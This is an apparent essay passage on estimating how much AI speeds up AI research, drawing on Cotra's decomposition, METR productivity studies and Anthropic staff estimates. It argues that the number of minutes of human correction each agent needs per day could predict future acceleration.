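1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If each supplied half of the old pace, and only algorithms have sped up, they must now be improving three times as fast (3 × ½ + ½ = 2). Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
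2. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour must have sped up 4- to 9-fold.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra's guess for the present is about 10.

Anthropic's employees informally report a speed-up of about 12, which fits surprisingly well. But the calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers work faster has every reason to give them more computing power for experiments too. Accounting for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress in algorithms is proportional to

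labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45.

If algorithms are improving 2.5 times as fast as before and experiment compute has only followed its old trend, labour must have sped up 5.3-fold. If experiment compute is at twice its old trend, labour need only have sped up 3-fold.

Earlier attempts to measure the speed-up of labour disagreed even more. In February, METR reported an experiment in which AI made software developers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR (2026) thought this was probably too low, because developers who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to take part, and they left out the tasks where it would help most. In April, Anthropic's employees estimated their own speed-up at about 4 times on average. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says the natural reading of that figure is that AI helps the company as much as if, without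 AI, its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour. It calls this very unlikely. In May, METR (2026) criticised the sample size and questions of an earlier survey of the same kind, and noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

Counting what researchers produce doesn't solve the problem. In July METR (2026) asked how much more research someone gets done if they write eight times as much code. The answer depends on how much code matters compared with everything else, and some of the extra code may contribute nothing, for instance if people wrote it because they enjoy making programs with AI. The product formula applies to a laboratory too, where raw output has grown 8-fold but nobody knows what share of it serves the research.

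So the reply is right in principle, and a good measurement of the speed-up would describe the present better than any index of coherence. The measurement is less useful for predicting what comes next, because people currently supply much of the coherence. A researcher sets the goal, notices when an agent has drifted from it and corrects the agent. If each agent needs 30 minutes of correction a day, one person can keep 16 agents working through an eight-hour day. If the agents improve so that each needs 5 minutes, the same person can manage 96, and if they need none, only computing power limits the number. Removing the last few minutes of correction therefore adds far more agents than removing the first few, and today's speed-up doesn't show how many minutes are left.

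This is also why the Epoch and METR results are compatible. Agents that reach 15% of a human result when working alone can still double the speed of a company whose staff know which results to throw away. The superhuman AI researcher in the November forecasts has to work without those people. Extending the speed-up to that point assumes that agents will learn to correct their own work at about the rate they have learned their other skills.

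Experts and experienced forecasters seem to agree that success at long, unsupervised work would be stronger evidence of faster AI progress than success at short tasks. In the pilot study behind METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), both groups estimated the chance of a three-fold acceleration in AI progress. Their estimates would hardly change if AI beat humans at day-long research tasks, since many expected that by 2027 anyway. If AI beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the median estimate would rise to 20.5% among experts and 18% among forecasters.

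Forecasters would still need evidence that a separate coherence term improves their forecasts. For each new model, companies could record how many minutes of correction an agent needs per day of work and how much the model speeds up research over the following six months. If correction time predicts the speedup better than existing benchmarks do, forecasters should use it; otherwise, they can leave coherence out.
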